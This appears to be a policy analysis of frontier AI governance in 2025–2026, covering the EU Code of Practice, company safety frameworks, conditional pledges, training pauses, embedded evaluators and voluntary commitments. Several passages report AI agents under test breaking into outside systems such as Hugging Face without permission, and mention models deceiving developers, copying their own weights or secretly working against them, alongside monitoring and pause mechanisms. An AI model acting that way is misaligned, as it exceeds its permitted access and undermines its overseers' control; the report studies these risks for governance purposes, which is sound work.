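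Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission's AI Office, in four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government could comment on three drafts, published between November 2024 and March 2025. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late but less than ten months after the first meeting. JTC 21, the European standards committee for AI, needed over three years from the Commission's request to produce one cited standard. The code was faster partly because the chairs controlled the text and no national body had to vote on it.

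The first draft of the text was an outline with many open questions. The second added performance indicators, which the third removed. The safety and security chapter had 16 commitments in the third draft and 10 in the final version, but the drafters merged some of them, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the duties became weaker.

The first draft of the Code named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider. The final Code requires providers to look for risks to fundamental rights, but the four risks they must always assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, the drafters mostly chose the harms that safety researchers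 emphasise.

By August 2025, most Western frontier developers had signed at least part of the Code, but the leading Chinese developers had not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

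Meta's refusal to sign matters less than refusing an ordinary pledge would, because the Act binds Meta either way. Meta must show compliance another way and may face more questions from the AI Office. Signing also brings less legal protection than a company might expect. The Parliament's researchers point out that only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) describes a complainant's suggestion that the Commission adopt the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. It would then matter less which companies had signed.

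The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to judge enforcement by the number of fines, and the early evidence is mostly about what the duties mean. In October the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined Commitment 8, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. Providers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The report interprets each measure from its wording, legal context and purpose, then adds recommendations and a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles.

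An auditor could use such a checklist to ask for names, job descriptions and reporting lines. The same commitment also requires a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to inspect because a company can hold training sessions and publish a policy while its managers ignore bad news.

Some duties still lack usable content. The European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into energy use by general-purpose models by asking the Commission to do what the Act intended (*Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). Energy use is much easier to measure than loss of control, so this is a discouraging sign for harder subjects.

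### The same words for different duties

Governments can agree to promote "safety" and mean different things by it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) studied this in official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It counted which words appeared within 15 words of each other and scored each pair by how much more often they appeared together than chance predicts. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together. For example, if "safety" and "health" each occurred in 10 percent of passages, chance predicts that both would occur in 1 percent. If both occurred in 5 percent, the pair would score about 0.54.

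The word most closely tied to safety was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American ones (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.242). Guo and Zhang probably go too far in concluding that the three governments are regulating different objects under one vocabulary. The texts include a detailed European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which would use words differently even if the governments agreed. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security. Still, the study gives a good reason to check what each government means by a shared term before counting it as an agreement.

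Incident-reporting duties are specific enough to compare more closely. The table compares those in the Illinois frontier law, the EU Code and Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
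| A death | 72 hours, if loss of control caused it | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, if it meets the state's definition | 2 days | 2 days |
| A model deceives its developer and raises catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | 72 hours | Not reportable on that ground alone | Not reportable on that ground alone |

All three require prompt reports of serious events, so a summit communiqué could truthfully describe them as consistent. But safety researchers may most want the warning in the last row, which only the Illinois law clearly requires. Of the other two, the Code comes closest, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. The EU texts also cover serious harm to fundamental rights, which the Illinois law does not mainly address. A developer could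 therefore have to report an incident in one place but not the other.

### When overlapping standards help

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend having many overlapping bodies. They compare AI governance to the internet, where several organisations set technical rules without a central authority, and argue that duplication makes the system more resilient and creates natural experiments. They also want standards bodies to admit more governments, companies and civil society groups, particularly from poorer countries.

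The comparison with internet standards works best for coordination problems. Companies follow internet protocols because ignoring them would cut them off from everyone else, whereas a company that chooses an easier safety test may save money and release its product sooner. Kerry and colleagues concede part of this point, noting that engineers had to add security and privacy to the internet later.

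Overlapping standards can raise or lower safety, depending largely on whether a regulator requires a company to meet both or just one. Suppose that, for the earlier limit of 1 percent, one standard requires 50 test requests and another requires 299. A company that must meet both will run 299 and can use the same records for each. If either certificate is enough, the company will run only 50.

Many companies would have found it convenient if certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, had satisfied the AI Act's rules on quality management. The European Commission refused to allow this because it found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their idea of risk and in the purpose of the management system. A company's management system may serve mainly to protect the company's objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people.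 The refusal meant that companies had to duplicate some work and JTC 21 had to write EN 18286, but accepting the certificate would have let companies replace the legal duty with a different one.

Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a product built to harmonised standards and checked internally would still count as high-risk. Some companies had hoped otherwise, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

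Regulators can save companies work by using the same test results, even if they don't accept each other's conclusions. If an evaluator runs 299 requests and keeps complete records, an American agency and the AI Office can both use the results and apply their own limits. This requires a common format, access to the underlying records and some confidence in the evaluator, which are easier to agree on than a single definition of acceptable risk. Accepting another regulator's certificate outright makes sense only where the standard behind it is at least as strict on the same subject, which is the condition Illinois sets for federal rules on audits.

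## Company safety frameworks and promises that depend on rivals

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large frontier developers follow the safety frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such frameworks, and each has at some point made part of its own depend on what other companies do.

### From a capability to a decision

A company first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, or the company cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft. Finally, somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough to continue training the model or to release it.

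OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. In August 2026, a model called Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused all work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, although it had not yet classified the model.

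A Critical rating from OpenAI does not prevent a model's release. On 5 November, OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. Withholding the model from everyone would therefore also have had a downside.

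Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar sequence and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Version compared | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3 (September 2025) |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
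| What crossing a threshold triggers | The company's own planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release or, at the Critical level, during development | Safeguards and a review of the safety argument before release |

The frameworks look alike but cover different dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they followed their frameworks after running quite different tests.

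OpenAI's text is also out of date. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from isolated research to employee use and another before public release.

### How the format spread

Anthropic (2026) says, on a page that records each revision of its policy, that it wanted to offer an example other companies could draw on. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes one way practices spread in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become much more interested in them. Amodei has an obvious interest in promoting this account. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing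 the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because it helps them get hired.

Imitation matters less now that California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a framework. But companies have started to address their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations, and Anthropic handles California's SB 53 requirements outside its main policy. An auditor may therefore examine the legal document but not the voluntary one, which contains the promises about pausing.

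### Who can stop a model

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only after approving the assessment. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it. This gives two more bodies a veto where competition is most likely to distort the company's judgement. The trust has less power over the policy itself, since the board only has to consult the trust before changing it.

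OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

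A board's formal power has little effect if others refuse to accept its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and cloud supplier, and Altman returned within days. The board's stated reason was a lack of candour, not a dangerous model, but employees, investors and cloud suppliers could presumably reverse a safety decision in the same way.

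Employees can also push for more caution. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees its unredacted risk reports and lets staff report breaches anonymously. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 after researchers had left the company and spoken publicly about existential risks, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Their departures may have influenced him, though he gave other reasons.

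Anthropic has also had to consider public shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. When Amodei publicised a six-week training delay eleven days after the listing, the shares rose by about 7 percent. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

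### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy originally contained a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause.

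On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of its safety policy. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could replace rare experts in designing new biological weapons make a strong case that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal it. This would probably require security that can withstand most operations by capable states. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to the most likely routes to such weapons, and to suggest policies for detecting and responding to them.

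Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. In the cooperation problem among six developers, each one's restraint always benefited the rest. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a careful company could leave everyone worse off by stopping alone.

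The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and written a conditional promise then. Employees, customers and officials who relied on the original text had no reason to think it depended on competitors. The company also acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise after 29 months, before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

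One reasonable defence of the change is that if Anthropic expected to break the promise under pressure, it was better to admit this early. Another is that the new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report on its models' risks, including any it considers significant in absolute terms even if rivals create similar ones. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, though these are "not hard commitments". California's legislature made a similar trade-off when it dropped audits from SB 53 and kept disclosure.

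A company that writes its own rules can also respond to a breach by relaxing the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The delay was trivial and the extension was probably sensible, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company had revised a rule for good reasons or for its own convenience. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year, although several made only minor changes.

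### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise with three conditional ones. OpenAI's framework has a clause that works in the opposite direction, according to The Decoder.

| Company | If this happens | The company will do this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
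| Anthropic | Strong evidence indicates that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | Delay until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs |
| Anthropic | A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its own requirements, provided overall risk does not rise |

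Here, "highly capable" covers only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help bring about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but met neither condition would not trigger either promise to delay.

Neither promise covers the most obvious kind of race, in which several companies are close together and one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

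The promise to match careful competitors is also weaker than it looks, because it binds a developer only when it is the last one without strong safeguards. Suppose six developers have highly capable models and all make this promise. If none of them has strong safeguards, all six can carry on without breaking it. If four have strong safeguards and two do not, neither of the two has to improve, because the other also lacks them.

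A promise to match rivals' safeguards works much better when there are fewer developers. If five rivals each have an independent 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, all five will have them 33 percent of the time. A company with one rival would have to match it 80 percent of the time. Anthropic must also have strong evidence about its rivals' safety, so the promise may not take effect if careful rivals are secretive. An evaluator that several companies trust could supply that evidence, which is the broker's role in an assurance game.

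A single careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. The proviso about overall risk may offer little protection, because once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, a second one may appear to add little risk. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind included a broader condition, warning that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. One reckless frontier developer could therefore lead several others to weaken their safeguards without breaking any promises.

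### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

The clauses on delay may soon apply. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that the speed-up was between about 1.3 and 3 times, and thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

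The definition leaves room for dispute. Progress must have doubled, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to produce still greater acceleration. In July, four months before the report, Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not cover cases where AI speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to METR that he had reached many of the same conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

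Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could help others go faster. Under the policy, crossing the threshold would require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. It would require a delay only if Anthropic also had a clear lead or strong evidence that its competitors were safe.

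### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations without permission. The most serious case was a July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of the training of its next models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was still on hold on 18 August. Another incident on 20 September led OpenAI to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By 18 November, OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

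Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that smaller-scale research continues. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

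None of these pauses depended on a rival doing the same. Both companies said they paused to improve their own security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as intended. Anthropic had argued in February that stopping alone could be self-defeating, but it evidently found stopping alone for a few weeks acceptable. A longer pause, which its old policy might have required, would be a harder test of its willingness to stop alone. Companies also benefit directly from keeping their agents out of other people's systems, so these pauses are weak evidence that they would accept similar delays mainly for the benefit of others.

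Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see when training starts. However, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October. A false statement there carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic continued to release products, including two new models on 9 November. According to Amodei, an earlier decision set the company back more. He wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June.

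### Employees and the call to slow down

In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone and that the tools to slow down together did not yet exist, but they did not call for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

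The statement's signatories agreed on less than the list of names suggests. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach over panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in, although the statement he signed was addressed to the government. In Heclo's terms, the signatories were closer to an issue network than to a coalition. A senior scientist's signature also does not commit their employer.

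On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, and did so without waiting for anyone else.

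Altman replied that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had therefore promised to match only the step that a company could take alone, and it made that promise almost immediately.

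### Embedded evaluators in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic had both appointed evaluators by late November, but on different terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
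| Anthropic | METR | Six people with employee-level access | Small team for a large company |
| Anthropic | Accenture | First embedded evaluator that Anthropic named | Anthropic pays it and has a joint business with it |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, for four months, study whether models could secretly work against their developers | Needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
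| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Narrower than METR proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Examines OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models to help monitor training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

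Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more access but raises doubts about their capacity and independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks, which Anthropic used as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025. Several evaluators published an open letter opposing such ties, because an evaluator that relies on a developer for other business has a reason to avoid upsetting it.

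OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, can talk only to certain staff and will mostly stay for a few months. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. But the agreements contain some useful protections. OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

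Formal access may also be of little use if employees are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

Amodei most wanted evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments covers this, though OpenAI calls them a first phase and plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027. Until evaluators check this at both OpenAI and Anthropic, neither company can be confident that the other is keeping its promises, and Anthropic will struggle to get the strong evidence that its own conditional promises require.

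## Joint pledges by companies and governments, and whether they are kept

OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling a promise it had made with five other companies at the White House on 29 September 2026. Governments have obtained joint promises like this since 2023. Four involve most frontier developers: the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris call of November 2026. All four are voluntary, and no government can fine a company for breaking one.

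### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight commitments it had negotiated with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and to let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study AI's risks to society, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

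The text set no deadlines or pass marks and named nobody to check compliance. A company could say that outsiders had tested its model after a brief review by one consultant. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023. All the promises were to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

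The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, as their summit in Seoul opened. Sixteen companies signed at once and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

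This pledge was much more specific, because anyone could check whether a company had published a document by a known date. The promise to stop was also stronger than anything in the 2023 text. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the pledge assigned nobody to decide whether a company had crossed one.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page Accord at a White House meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the Accord's four layers of oversight.

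The company first sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that year. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

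The Accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit after testing for different things, a weakness the Illinois law shares. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court. The Accord allows for its measures to become law later.

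### The Paris call of November 2026

President Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris call on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), about fifty people took part, some by video. They included heads of state and government, the US Treasury secretary, researchers and the executives of seven AI companies. The meeting continued talks that political leaders and company executives had begun at the G7 in Évian in June.

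The signatories made commitments in three areas. First, they would build a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and a shared public repository. Second, developers would disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to interrupt a running model, and strengthen internal oversight. Third, the signatories would improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.

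Unlike the other three pledges, the Paris call gives governments their own tasks. They are to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and they plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks.

The declaration's strictest sentence promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", together with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on what standards those authorities set or recognize. The European Commission has not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, so for now companies have little to comply with. Other passages are looser. The common framework "would be supported" by technical standards, and the repository "could encompass" the results of stress tests. The French communiqué specified no timetable or sanctions, according to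 Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Even the official texts differ. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters on which participants agreed results were urgent. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same sentence without that word. The difference may be an editing slip, but one of the main disputes is whether outsiders can verify what companies claim.

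### Who signed and who did not

Reports differ on who signed the Paris call. Some give seven companies, which is the number whose executives attended. The official list, which the Canadian prime minister's office published with the declaration, contains ten companies, six governments and four civil society organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan among the first endorsers. Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, but Japan is not on the official list. The declaration is still open to new signatories.

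| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
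| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No |
| Other companies | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 01.AI, G42, IBM, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | None | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Governments | United States (convenor) | United Kingdom and South Korea (convenors) | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |

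Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign the Paris call, and its other signatories mostly make less advanced models or other products, such as Synthesia's video avatars. More American frontier developers signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Chinese developers are the largest gap in participation. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company signed any of the other pledges. BetaKit points out that neither the American nor the Chinese government endorsed the Paris call, and questions how effective it can be without them.

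The American absence was unsurprising. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Finland and Norway, issued a statement asking UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. On the same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A week later he signed the Accord, which involves no other government.

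The Paris call was new in that several governments and several companies signed the same text. The French presidency made a broader claim, describing it as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is hard to accept, since the declaration itself cites the Seoul commitments.

### Scoring the earlier pledges

The two older pledges have existed long enough for researchers to study whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, giving credit for what each company had publicly disclosed.

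OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent on this promise, close to the average across all the promises. Much of the difference in security scores is therefore between companies that published something about their security and companies that published nothing.

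A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company can protect its weights well without describing how. Companies also have a stronger reason to withhold details about security than about other subjects, because those details may help a thief. Scores can also be too high, since a company earns credit for announcing a practice that its staff may ignore. Only someone with access to the company could correct either error. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that a company making a public promise should also disclose, in a form others can verify, how it is keeping it.

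The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies had to publish safety frameworks. Twelve companies had done so, compared with 20 signatories, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Some of the twelve were late. xAI, for example, issued a draft around the February 2025 deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

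Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that has since signed the Paris call. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, which Time reported in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

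These ratings do not measure compliance with the Seoul pledge. The pledge requires much less than a nuclear regulator would, so a company could honour it in full and still score badly. The ratings also assess only the documents, not whether anybody followed them. But Stelling and colleagues also found that almost none of the frameworks specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although the companies had promised in Seoul to set thresholds and to stop if they could not stay below them.

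### Two disputed cases

The studies measure what companies publish, and a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model shows how hard it is to establish that a company has broken a pledge. Google released an early version of the model in March 2025 and published details of its safety testing weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which include being open about how it tests models and how it involves outsiders. Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions are defensible, because the Seoul text does not specify how much a company must publish or require publication before release.

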